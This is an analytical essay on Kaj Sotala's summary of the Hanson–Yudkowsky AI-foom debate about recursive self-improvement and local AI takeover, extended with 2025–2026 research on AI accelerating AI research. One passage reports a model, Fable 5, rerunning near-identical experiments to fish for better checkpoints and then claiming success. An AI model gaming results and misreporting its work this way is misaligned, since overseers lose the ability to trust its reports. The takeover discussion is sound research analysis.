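# Kaj Sotala's Summary of the Hanson–Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate

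## What the summary is and how it traces the disagreement

In the AI-foom debate, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Most of the debate took place in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. In June 2011 they met at the trading firm Jane Street Capital to debate the motion that first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. The audience favored the motion by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and opposed it by 33 to 32 afterward. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, collected the blog posts, a transcript of the live debate and a few later pieces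 in a free ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Chapter 61, "AI-Foom Debate Summary" by Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI risk, covers the whole debate in 56 pages.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which machines that are better than humans at designing machines build ever more capable successors. Yudkowsky thought it would be driven by recursive self-improvement, in which a process's improvements make it better at finding further improvements to itself. In a hard takeoff, or "foom", an AI goes from modest ability to being the dominant force on Earth, very fast in human terms. A takeoff is local if one project or one AI pulls far ahead of everyone else, and global if many actors advance together and share the gains. Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff. Hanson expected a global one, and he thought it would probably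 start with emulations ("ems"), software copies of particular human brains, rather than with hand-coded AI.

### How Sotala made the chapter

In a LessWrong thread about the Jane Street debate, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, one reader reported spending at least twenty hours on the original debate's fifty-odd posts. Another asked for someone to write up Yudkowsky's case, as Hanson had just done for his own. In spring 2012, according to LessWrong's wiki page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of Yudkowsky's institute, asked Sotala for a summary and analysis. Other work delayed it, and in November 2012 Sotala posted an unfinished draft, partly because a reader wanted to see it. The published version is dated 28 January 2013.

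The published chapter still looks a little unfinished. The draft's table of contents listed "Conclusions" after "Wrap-up", but the chapter ends with "Wrap-up". Sotala opens that section by saying that the two men fail to reach agreement, and he names no winner. The analysis that Muehlhauser had asked for consists of two short passages marked "Analysis". In one, Sotala connects Yudkowsky's thoughts on local manufacturing to a paper by John Storrs Hall and to Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much speeding up one part of a task can speed up the whole.

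In the other passage, Sotala criticizes Yudkowsky's central concept of optimization power, which is a process's ability to hit very small targets in a very large space of possibilities. Yudkowsky says that evolution has this power but star formation doesn't, because one star's success does nothing for the next. Sotala objects that stars form out of matter that earlier processes had already arranged, so one could call that a cumulative search too. Sotala leaves this objection unanswered, but Yudkowsky had addressed it in "The First World Takeover", one of the posts Sotala was summarizing. Yudkowsky granted that stars make planets more likely, but argued that a star, unlike a replicator's lineage, doesn't search its neighborhood for something that does better by some criterion and then search again from that point.

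An editor's note at the start of the chapter warns that it contains many direct quotations from earlier chapters, not all of them marked, and that readers should credit ideas to their original authors. That can be difficult. For example, Sotala reproduces under Hanson's name a list of fifteen factors that decide how far one competitor outruns the others, and the list looks like part of Hanson's case against a runaway winner. But Hanson told Yudkowsky under the original post that he had edited the list to include many of Yudkowsky's suggestions.

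### What the new order adds and hides

Sotala arranges the debate by topic. He begins with Yudkowsky's argument from optimization power, then covers self-improvement and hard takeoff. He then gives Hanson's objections and picture of the future, and finishes with the disputes over architecture, knowledge sharing between AIs, and locality.

Sotala's summary helps the reader by putting objections close to their answers. Hanson opened the debate with UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools improve one another until it can take over the world, and asked why anyone who laughs at UberTool should believe in a runaway AI. This argument takes up the first three chapters of the ebook, and Yudkowsky's main answer doesn't come until chapter 24. In the summary they are a page apart. Sotala also explains what a search space is, which the posts mostly leave unexplained, and brings in Hanson's June 2008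 posts on who gained from earlier economic transitions, which MIRI did not reprint.

Sotala's summary obscures when each argument was made. He writes "Hanson replies" and "Yudkowsky answers" throughout, whether the answer came the same day or three years later. In the part on architecture, he moves from Hanson's 2008 defense of Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer, to an analogy with New York City that Hanson used at Jane Street in 2011, without giving dates. At the end, he states Yudkowsky's position through a long quotation from Hanson, in which the AI takes over within a few weeks. Four days after the post Sotala quotes, Yudkowsky published his own list of positions, "What I Think, If Not Why", in which he wrote that his argument would work just as well if the rise took two years.

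Sotala keeps to the forecasts and leaves out a quarrel over the project of building a Friendly AI (one with values safe for humanity). Hanson had described the project as something close to a declaration of total war on everybody else, and Yudkowsky thought this was a likely source of the emotion behind the whole disagreement. Omitting the quarrel makes the two men seem calmer than they were.

Early readers on LessWrong liked the summary. One had tried several times to follow the debate and found it very helpful. Another called it much more manageable than the posts and noticed nothing important missing. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), judged it "competent and fair" but said it added very little, and he didn't quite see the point of including it in the book. However, he had just read the book's other seven hundred pages, and the chapter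 is most useful to people who haven't.

### Six points of agreement and two numbers

Sotala's overview starts from "Setting the Stage", the post of 18 November 2008 in which Hanson wrote down what he took to be common ground:

1. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and is well worth thinking about now.
2. It could come through direct hand-coding, which would need a few big insights and lots of little ones, or through emulations of human brains.
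3. It will more likely than not appear within a century, even though progress so far doesn't strongly suggest the next few decades.
4. Mathematics and deep insights, especially about probability, can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogies.
5. Long-term historical trends are suggestive of the future, but not strongly so.
6. Some people should be working on how to make machine intelligence "friendly".

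Sotala omits Hanson's further point that many people say silly things on this subject and that it's better to ignore them than to try to believe the opposite. He also makes Hanson sound a little more certain. Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky "seem to agree", while Sotala writes that Hanson "establishes" that they do.

The same thing happens, with worse results, to the main disagreement, which is about the chance that a single hand-coded AI will go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. In the post, Hanson put the chance below 1% and guessed at Yudkowsky's estimate, writing that "he seems to put it as over 10%". Sotala reports that guess as Yudkowsky's own estimate.

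It was a low guess. When a reader under the original post asked whether the debate was about a probability of 0.1 against one of 0.01 for the next hundred years, Yudkowsky replied that his figure for the century was above 70%. Hanson repeated his figure of under 1% and agreed that the gap was substantial. The ebook and Sotala's summary both omit this exchange, so anyone who relies on the summary will think the two men were about a factor of ten apart, when it was more like seventy. At 10% against 1% they might have had little to argue about in practice, since Hanson granted at Jane Street that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody ought to be working on the problem, but a figure of 70% means Yudkowsky thought it would probably happen.

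### From one sudden AI to a count of insights

A crux is a claim that one side of a disagreement couldn't change its mind about without also changing its conclusion. Sotala doesn't use the word, but in his wrap-up he works down through a series of cruxes, nearly all of them from "Wrapping Up", which Hanson posted on 7 December 2008.

Hanson thought that history gives us reason to watch, some time in the next century, for a transition lasting several years to global growth a hundred or a thousand times faster. He therefore didn't dispute speed by itself. But he couldn't believe that this growth would happen inside one project, and he wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality."

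To see what locality depends on, he distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the small modular features such as the facts and routines a mind holds. If a large community of AI developers has paying customers, common standards and shared content, and AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, at a rate that depends on the content already there, the whole sector may grow very quickly. But it is hard to see how one project would leave the others behind, because they all draw on the same content. One project could pull ahead only if architecture mattered a great deal, so that one team could have something the rest lacked.

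Even one good idea isn't enough, because the lead it gives a team lasts only until others copy it. To overtake the world, a project needs a series of powerful ideas, each making the system good enough to find the next. Hanson estimated the effect of twenty such ideas and thought it fell far short. He was left asking how powerful architecture is, and how many architectural insights anyone can find and how quickly.

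Hanson introduced this conclusion with "I suspect". Sotala writes that "the disagreement may be a disagreement about how powerful architecture is" without attributing the idea to Hanson, so one debater's diagnosis reads like a neutral summarizer's finding. After the Jane Street debate, Hanson again wrote that the key issue was how chunky and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking are.

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's account of the disagreement to a fair extent. He described wearing himself out on a walk thinking about how much of the AI problem compresses into large insights and how much is "unavoidable nitty-gritty", and in his list of positions he favored architecture. In his closing statement at Jane Street, he said Hanson's view depended on two beliefs: that the causes of intelligence divide into many small pieces developed by many different people, and that any one team does only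 a small fraction of the thinking. This description is close to Hanson's own, and it's the best evidence in the book that the two men had come to see the dispute in similar terms, but Sotala left it out of his wrap-up.

The argument about insights matters more to Hanson's position than to Yudkowsky's. Hanson doubted a local takeoff mainly because he thought powerful insights were scarce, so evidence that they are plentiful would remove his main objection. Yudkowsky thought an AI might also take off by acquiring far more hardware, so losing the argument about insights would have weakened his case but not defeated it.

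### Yudkowsky's black boxes

Yudkowsky gave his own diagnosis on 8 December, in "True Sources of Disagreement". He was bothered most by how Hanson set up the problem, with "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans". In Hanson's future the boxes are cheaper and there are more of them, and the economy doubles every month instead of every sixteen years, but nobody opens a box to make the brain inside it bigger or faster, or to redesign it. Yudkowsky thought everything interesting would come from those changes. He pointed out that ten thousand researchers working for one year can't do the work of a hundred researchers working for a hundred years, and that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, although a human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's.

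Hanson left the boxes shut because he wanted to rely on vetted abstractions, simplified models that a research community has already tested and found useful on known cases. For him that meant above all the economics of growth. Yudkowsky called this a strong point, but he objected that economists had tested all those models on humans with ordinary brains, so the tests can't be used to predict what happens when the brains change. He also suspected that Hanson was applying the rule unevenly. Hanson's paper on economic growth with machine intelligence and Yudkowsky's rough model of chip designers who run on the chips they design both described worlds no one had observed, but Hanson complained about vetting only in Yudkowsky's case.

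Hanson answered that he had nothing against analyzing changed brains, provided people used tested tools. His simplest model already combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think into a single quantity of labor. This meets only part of Yudkowsky's complaint, because the model treats speed as interchangeable with headcount, which Yudkowsky denied, and represents a redesigned mind only as more labor. Hanson had also given specific reasons for doubting Yudkowsky's growth story. Yudkowsky said he had no problem with Hanson offering them, but he couldn't engage with the bare charge of "unvetted" because it gave him no standard to meet.

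Hanson had identified the same source of disagreement at the start. In "Setting the Stage" he wrote that the differences seemed to come, at a deeper level, from the sorts of abstractions each man relied on. When the ebook appeared, an economist writing for Econlib (2013) also reduced the debate to fallback positions. Yudkowsky's was that this time is different, and the economist's own was that he would believe it when he saw it. In 2008 there was no self-improving mind to observe, so Yudkowsky had to argue from evolution and simple equations, and Sotala puts that argument first.

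## How fast self-improvement could go

### From blind search to self-rewriting

Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff starts with the search space, the set of all possible solutions to a problem. In Sotala's example, someone who combines atoms at random will soon make a molecule that contains carbon, but will almost certainly never make a living cat. Since cats exist, some process must work much better than random search.

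Evolution builds on its successes. Sotala illustrates this with made-up numbers, in which a self-copying molecule has a 10^-30 chance of forming. If it then makes ten billion copies of itself, someone searching the universe's tidal pools at random becomes ten billion times more likely to find one. Some of the copies are imperfect, a few of those copy themselves better, and the search continues from them. Yudkowsky thought star formation lacked this feature, but Sotala doubted that the two processes differed in this way.

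In Yudkowsky's account, the speed of a search depends on its resources, its efficiency and its slope. Resources include computing power and population size. Efficiency is how much search a process gets out of each unit of resources. Slope is how good the nearby options are and how easy they are to reach. For example, evolution may reach a design six mutations away sooner than one three mutations away if each of the six steps brings a large benefit. Humans make up a tiny share of the planet's biomass, yet a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, so Yudkowsky concludes that efficiency matters far more than resources.

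Yudkowsky then names four ways a search can build on its own results. In a cascade, one development leads to another, as in the series of changes that separated humans from chimpanzees. A cycle is a cascade that repeats, with A improving B and B improving A. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. The last is recursion, or recursive self-improvement.

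Evolution had cascades, very little recursion and no insight, yet it produced better brains at a steady or rising rate. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as going from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky infers that better brain designs did not get harder to find, at least up to the human level. This is thin evidence because it comes from a single lineage, which we study only because it succeeded.

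An AI would add a recursion that human minds lack. Yudkowsky sorts what goes on in a mind into levels. At the bottom are particular problems, such as building a bridge. Above them come knowledge, then knowledge about how to discover things, then the brain's circuitry, and at the top the process that built the circuitry. For humans the top level is natural selection, and building a bridge or proving a theorem has never changed how it works. For an AI the top level is its programmers and, later, the AI itself. Suppose programmers ask an AI to write a better algorithm for storing its own memories. It can install the new algorithm in itself and start its next job with a better memory. Work at the bottom level has then changed the top level, which Yudkowsky says has never happened before.

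### What the equations allow

Sotala describes self-improvement by replacing the equation y = f(t) with dy/dt = f(y). In the first equation, progress depends only on how much time has passed, because something outside the system drives it at a fixed rate. In the second, the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. In his example, an investor who spends the interest from a bond every year collects a total of mt after t years, where m is the yearly interest. If the investor reinvests the interest instead, dy/dt = my, and the money grows as e^(mt).

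The bond is a poor advertisement for a hard takeoff, since exponential growth is what economies already do. Everything depends on the function f. A simple family to try is dy/dt = y^p with y(0) = 1, where p measures how strongly present ability raises the rate of improvement:

| p | Solution | Time needed for each doubling | y at t = 0.9 | y at t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)^2 | 41% longer than the last | 2.1 | 2.2 |
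| 1 | e^t | always the same | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | half as long as the last | 10 | 100 |

With p = 2, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter and the one after that an eighth. Infinitely many doublings fit into one unit, so y is infinite at t = 1. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so in practice the equation must stop applying before then. Yudkowsky used equations like these to explain why past trends, which lacked this feedback loop, are a bad guide to a future that has it. He didn't think anyone could work out an AI's growth rate by solving them.

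Yudkowsky also compared self-improvement to a pile of uranium, in which k is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. For an AI, k would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. If k is 0.99, one improvement produces about a hundred in total and the process dies out. If k is 1.01, the thousandth generation contains about 21,000 improvements. A small change in k near 1 therefore makes a large difference, and Yudkowsky thought extra hardware could cause such a change, as extra uranium does in a pile. But if k stays constant above 1 and the generations take equally long, growth is only exponential. For growth to be faster than that, either k has to keep rising or the generations have to get shorter.

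Two real programs could improve themselves, but only up to a point. An optimizing compiler rewrites other programs so that they run faster. It can speed itself up this way only once, because the faster version makes the same optimizations, which have already been applied to its own code. Eurisko, an AI system built by Douglas Lenat, used rules of thumb to solve problems and invent new rules of thumb, including rules for changing rules. It began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to extremes. After a while it found no more useful changes, which Lenat attributed to a lack of knowledge.

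Yudkowsky concluded from this that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up". The equations don't support that claim as stated. Only exactly exponential growth requires a coincidence (p = 1), and any p between 0 and 1 gives growth that continues forever without blowing up. The claim makes more sense as one about human perception. An AI could improve at a vast range of speeds, and only a narrow band of them would look gradual to us.

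### The antiprediction

Yudkowsky argued that we should expect an AI takeoff to last either less than a week or more than a century. He called this an antiprediction, a claim that sounds like a bold forecast but is supposed only to avoid assuming a coincidence. He measured time in serial operations (processor steps performed one after another) because a 2-gigahertz chip performs two billion of them a second, while a neuron fires about a hundred times. At the chip's speed, a week is about 10^15 operations and a century is about 10^19. If we have no idea how many operations a takeoff requires, it would be an odd coincidence for the number to fall between those two.

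The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on assuming, before seeing any evidence, that every power of ten is about equally likely over a range much wider than four of them. If the range runs from 10^9 operations, which take half a second, to 10^25, then the window from a week to a century holds a quarter of the probability, which is too much to ignore. Spreading the probability evenly over years would give a different answer. Counting in operations also assumes that processor speed is the bottleneck. If each improvement needs a long experiment or a new chip factory, the natural unit is months, and takeoff would probably take between a week and a century.

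Yudkowsky didn't need the antiprediction. He said a two-year takeoff would serve his argument equally well, and two years comes to about 10^17 operations, in the middle of the window.

Sotala leaves out an exchange about how much an AI's capability would have to grow, which followed from Hanson's post "What Core Argument?". Hanson guessed that going from unimportance to world domination meant more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth in capability, or some sixty doublings. Sixty doublings in a week would mean one about every three hours. Over two years, they would mean one every twelve days, still far faster than anything in economic history. But if ten doublings are enough, two years allows more than two months for each. Neither man had a way to measure how many doublings would be needed, which matters as much as the speed.

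### Hanson's objections

Hanson pointed out that feedback loops are not new. A larger population contains more inventors, cheaper transport lets industries work at a larger scale, and cheaper information storage lets firms study more of what they do. Many such loops have run at once for centuries, together producing exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate, and none has given one party control of the world. Later research supports him on the strength of ordinary loops. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, past discoveries help so little with new ones (p is well below 1 in the equation above) that steady growth requires ever more research effort.

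Yudkowsky returned to his point about black boxes, since all of those loops ran through unchanged human brains. He asked whether the last fifty years of progress would have taken as long if the researchers themselves had been running on the latest computer chips. They surely wouldn't have, but this shows only that the loop would be stronger with AI in it. If p rose from 0.3 to 0.8, progress would be much faster, but there would still be no explosion.

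Hanson demanded vetted abstractions because he thought new ideas should be tested where there are many cases to check them against. If you had a theory of how Newton and Einstein made their great leaps, he wrote, you should try it on ordinary insights, which are much more common. In his words, "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." Yudkowsky wasn't impressed by what had passed the economists' tests. One seminal growth model assumes that new ideas come from combining old ones. If they are combined three at a time, a hundred ideas offer 161,700 combinations to explore. Yudkowsky saw little evidence for this assumption. Hanson answered that every model has unrealistic parts, and that this is no reason to prefer a concept nobody has tested.

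Hanson then tested the concept against history. Yudkowsky's ranking implies that the arrival of humans was a much bigger event than farming or industry, since it brought in a new kind of optimizer while the other two only helped an existing one. Hanson found that all three transitions raised growth rates by similar factors. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 900 years among farmers, and every 15 years today. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. He also disputed the causes. Yudkowsky had credited writing and scientific thinking, but Hanson objected that few farmers could write and that what people wrote didn't help with farming. He thought farming began once people had learned enough about plants and animals to stay in one place, and that industry grew out of networks of specialists.

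Yudkowsky answered that he was trying to measure how fast information gets optimized, which production figures may not show. That may be true, but it means the best available data can't be used to test his theory, and his answer didn't include any other data that could.

Hanson (2013), in *Foom Debate, Again*, granted that an AI's power to redesign its own mind would be a new factor. However, dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, and growth had jumped only three times, so he didn't expect one more to set off a foom unless it was special in some way. Yudkowsky thought it was special. Statistics on past growth can't settle the disagreement, because no earlier factor involved a mind rewriting itself.

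The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, made a related criticism with thirteen more years of evidence. He thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on one very powerful abstraction and hadn't allowed for how messy its application to the real world would be. As a result, Yudkowsky expected a jump from very little self-improvement to a great deal, with hardly any time in between for people to learn and prepare. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, then produced powerful AI without any such jump. According to Ngo's summary, Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed AI would reach human-level generality by improving itself.

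Sotala's chapter describes a scenario in which researchers bring an AI to average human ability, more or less smoothly, while the AI contributes nothing to its own design. Yudkowsky considered this less likely than an AI that advances by improving itself, but he couldn't rule it out. He seems to have ruled out a scenario in which researchers then push the AI past the smartest humans and it keeps improving smoothly, without an intelligence explosion.

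### Measuring the loop in 2025 and 2026

AI systems now do part of the work of building AI. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Yudkowsky's top level is therefore still partly human, but the self-improvement loop exists and researchers can try to measure it.

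Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback loop would have to be for AI progress to keep speeding up with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. As with the exponent p, the loop sustains its own acceleration only if their measure is above 1. With rough values for the other parts of the loop, they find that it reaches this threshold if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive after a rise of 16 points, which works out at 9% a point. The true figure is probably lower because people tend to overrate such gains. On this estimate, the loop was getting stronger but was not self-sustaining. The calculation is very rough, and there is least data on the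 quantity that affects the result most.

Even a strong loop could run short of computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. If it can do so easily, an explosion driven by software alone is possible. If it can't, a million AI researchers will end up queuing for the same chips. Whitfill and Wu used data from four AI labs for 2014 to 2024 and measured substitutability on a scale where anything above 1 means easy replacement. When they counted raw computing power, they got 2.58. When they counted how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its best models, they got −0.10, in effect zero. These results lead to opposite forecasts, and I wouldn't trust either

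 of them very far. For want of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab in every year spent a third as much computing power on research as on training. That fixes the number of large experiments in advance, which makes it hard to learn how labs trade experiments against staff.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a modern version of k called the "recursive reproduction number", which compares how much improved AI helps later AI research with how quickly that research gets harder. When the number is above 1, gains compound from one generation of AI to the next. More money or computing power can speed up progress without changing this number, so fast progress doesn't prove that self-improvement is sustaining itself. Self-sustaining improvement may look ordinary at first, and it can stop once research gets hard enough.

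Burtsev's model also limits the speed of a takeoff. An improvement has to go into a new AI system before it can help with further research, and he considers six months a plausible delay. With a reproduction number of 2, a gain can then double at most once every six months, however much research the lab does. That is fast growth, but six months is far longer than a week. His numbers are illustrative because nobody has yet measured the main quantities.

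The closest look at a working lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that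 estimate.

The assessment is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. It doesn't show a self-sustaining loop, because a one-time improvement in tools could also double the pace, and Anthropic didn't hold its staff and computing power fixed. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the doubling is more significant than it sounds. Progress depends on more than researchers' work, so to double overall progress, AI must speed up the researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold. And because the easy discoveries are made first, AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation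 reaches superintelligence within a year. Her tenfold figure assumes that labor and experiments matter about equally and can partly replace each other, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether AI can supply what Yudkowsky called insight. They gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol got 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by reusing older methods. Fable 5 got no real improvement. It reran nearly identical experiments, which it said was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and then claimed success. Newer models that already knew the human method still couldn't fully match it. This was a single task, and both original models have since been replaced,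 but the results give no sign of an AI that can run the self-improvement loop alone.

Epoch's result is compatible with METR's. Epoch tested AI working by itself, while METR studied a company where people and AI work together. AI can save researchers a lot of time without coming up with their best ideas. In that case, the speed-up may not last. Cunningham and colleagues show that when AI improves only some parts of the research, progress can speed up and then stall on the parts AI can't improve.

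## Whether architecture or accumulated content matters more

Hanson expected developers to share the content that made their AIs better. If a hundred teams each make one small improvement a week and share it, every AI in the group gains a hundred improvements a week, and a team that works alone has to make a hundred a week by itself to keep up. Yudkowsky thought architecture mattered more. A new design may not fit anyone else's system, so the team that finds one could keep its lead.

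### Hanson's case for content

Hanson relied heavily on the views of Douglas Lenat, who created Eurisko. Eurisko's stall convinced Lenat that architecture is overrated and that AIs mainly lack knowledge. He wanted people to keep adding knowledge to Cyc until it knew enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. In "I Heart Cyc", Hanson called this a reasonable view. He added that Yudkowsky ought to take Lenat's conclusion seriously, since Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built.

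In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to cities. By his figures, real estate in the New York area was worth more than a quarter of all real estate in developed countries. Yet the city's layout dates from the time of horses and typewriters, and nobody fully understands why it works. In theory, a team that understood cities deeply could build a better one, attract everybody, and use the profits to conquer the world. Nobody worries about this, because a good city depends on getting many details right, and no one knows enough to redesign them all at once. Yudkowsky answered at Jane Street that intelligence is more like a car than a city, because it is a single machine with inputs and outputs.

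Nobody can copy New York's people into a new city, but Hanson himself expected serious AI projects to translate Cyc's knowledge into new formats. This weakens the city analogy, because if content is that easy to transfer, an AI with a better architecture doesn't have to start without any.

Hanson also cited research on innovation in economics and ecology, which finds that most progress comes from many small gains. To show how unusual an AI takeover would be, he imagined a series of twenty deep insights, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness and so enables it to find the next. Together they multiply its effectiveness by 2^20, or about a million. Hanson thought a takeover required far more growth than this, enough to take more than sixty such insights.

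The result depends heavily on how much each insight multiplies effectiveness. Twenty insights that each multiply it by 1.5 give a factor of about 3,300, while twenty that each multiply it by ten give 10^20, which is about what Hanson said a takeover needs. Sotala reports Hanson's claim that a factor of a million isn't enough, but omits that Hanson then invites readers to imagine many more insights or much more powerful ones.

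### Yudkowsky's case for architecture

Yudkowsky thought Cyc's poor results counted against Lenat's theory. In Sotala's summary he calls them "mild evidence", but in the original comments he wrote that almost all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. He proposed testing an AI by replacing every English word in it with a random string of symbols and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well. Cyc could perhaps still count and check some simple logic, but nothing would connect its symbols to the world. Hanson objected that conversation is also a kind of action, and that the same treatment would leave a human unable to converse.

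By 2011 Hanson admitted that Cyc still didn't learn fast. He suggested that it might need more content, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or the wrong format. Blaming the format partly concedes that architecture matters, because when Lenat and a colleague argued in 1993 that content was the bottleneck, they classed representation, the form in which a system holds its knowledge, with architecture.

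Yudkowsky's favorite evidence for the importance of architecture was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Chimps have mostly the same brain areas as humans, so a fairly small difference in design seems to have made an enormous difference in ability. He compared this to a telephone number, since dialing 90% of his number correctly doesn't reach someone who is 90% Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Hanson attributed the gap between humans and chimps to culture. Humans could save knowledge that chimps lose when they die, and culture brings only small benefits until a species has enough language, and enough uses for what it learns, to keep it going. He also thought chimps were clever enough for simple jobs in human society but, like most animals, wouldn't take orders. Even if one key change separated the two species, he saw no reason to expect a long series of further changes that would take AIs far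 beyond humans. His account still needs some change in the brain that made culture possible, so it reduces the role of architecture but doesn't eliminate it. The telephone number example supports Hanson almost as well as Yudkowsky, because a number works only when every digit is right, and Hanson was the one who said that details matter.

Yudkowsky also argued that even if content is important, Hanson still had to show that there are no master tricks for gaining it faster. The scientific method, he said, looks like one. Hanson answered that science had needed a large enough community of people in contact with each other, but no change to their brains.

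Finally, Yudkowsky returned to his point that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human. Separate brains pool their efforts badly, so hiring twice as many scientists, he said, produces twice as many papers but not twice as much science. An AI that could use all its hardware as one mind might therefore outdo all of humanity. Sotala records no reply from Hanson. But humans pool their efforts by talking, and a community of AIs that could exchange knowledge directly might pool theirs much better.

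### Whether AIs can share what they learn

Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could trade knowledge with one another. Two AIs that independently form a concept of an apple would in effect think about apples in different languages, even if they had the same source code. In 2008 nobody could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new AI, and Yudkowsky expected that developers would usually find it easier to let each system learn everything from scratch. Improvements to an AI's code would be just as hard to trade. General insights might be easier to share, but only between AIs that already understood AI theory, and he expected a takeoff to be under way by then.

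Hanson answered with examples from the history of technology. Early cars came in many designs, some of them steam-powered. Then manufacturers, suppliers, filling stations and repair shops settled on common standards, and anyone who kept to an unusual design lost out. Programming languages also improve faster when they have many users. He thought AI systems were incompatible because their designers cared more about writing papers than about making working products, and that commercial developers would behave differently. Yudkowsky was describing a young field and Hanson a mature one, so their disagreement depends largely on whether standards form before an AI takes off.

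In the original post, Hanson wrote that creating human-level intelligence by "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy". Sotala puts it more mildly, writing that such an AI also needs a considerable amount of content. Yudkowsky asked whether babies weren't an example of raw data fed into a good architecture. Hanson replied that babies inherit a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that adults then teach them. Yudkowsky said he pictured an AI in much the same way, but with substantially less built in at the start. By then they were arguing about how much a new mind needs to begin with, a much smaller disagreement than their original one.

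### Hanson's lists of 2011

After the Jane Street debate, Hanson (2011) described in *Debating Yudkowsky* how "chunky and powerful" an insight would have to be for an AI to take over. Only one team could have it, and it would have to be so good that an AI that started out knowing almost nothing would, within weeks, know more than the rest of the world combined. Hanson didn't count the advantages of running on silicon or being able to edit one's own code, because every AI team would have those.

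Sotala leaves out the lists of arguments that Hanson then gave. Yudkowsky had offered six reasons to expect powerful insights. The chimp comparison supplied two of them and the invention of science a third. The other three, with Hanson's replies, were:

| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, so abilities share a common factor. | Brain chemistry, or a tendency for able people to have children together, could explain this without any difference in architecture. |
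| Humans make many specific mistakes in reasoning. | These may be the price of fast, cheap thinking, and they may do little harm in ordinary life. |
| Researchers who work on general AI concentrate on architecture and share little content. | They are a small community, and most AI researchers collect small insights. |

Hanson gave five reasons to think powerful insights are rare. Two were the research on innovation and Lenat's experience. He added that older AI researchers see most new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. He also argued that the first humans, like the first farmers and the first industrial societies, could not immediately support more people, but their capacity to do so grew faster. He took this to mean that any improvement in the brain had mainly helped innovations to spread. His last reason, which has held up best, was that most AI successes come when hardware gets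 cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale.

A reader pointed out that even if insights into AI are small, the first AI that is better than the best human researcher might find ten or a hundred times as many of them per week, which could give it a large advantage. The answer to Hanson's question about whether insights come in large chunks therefore settles less than he thought.

### AlphaGo Zero and deep learning

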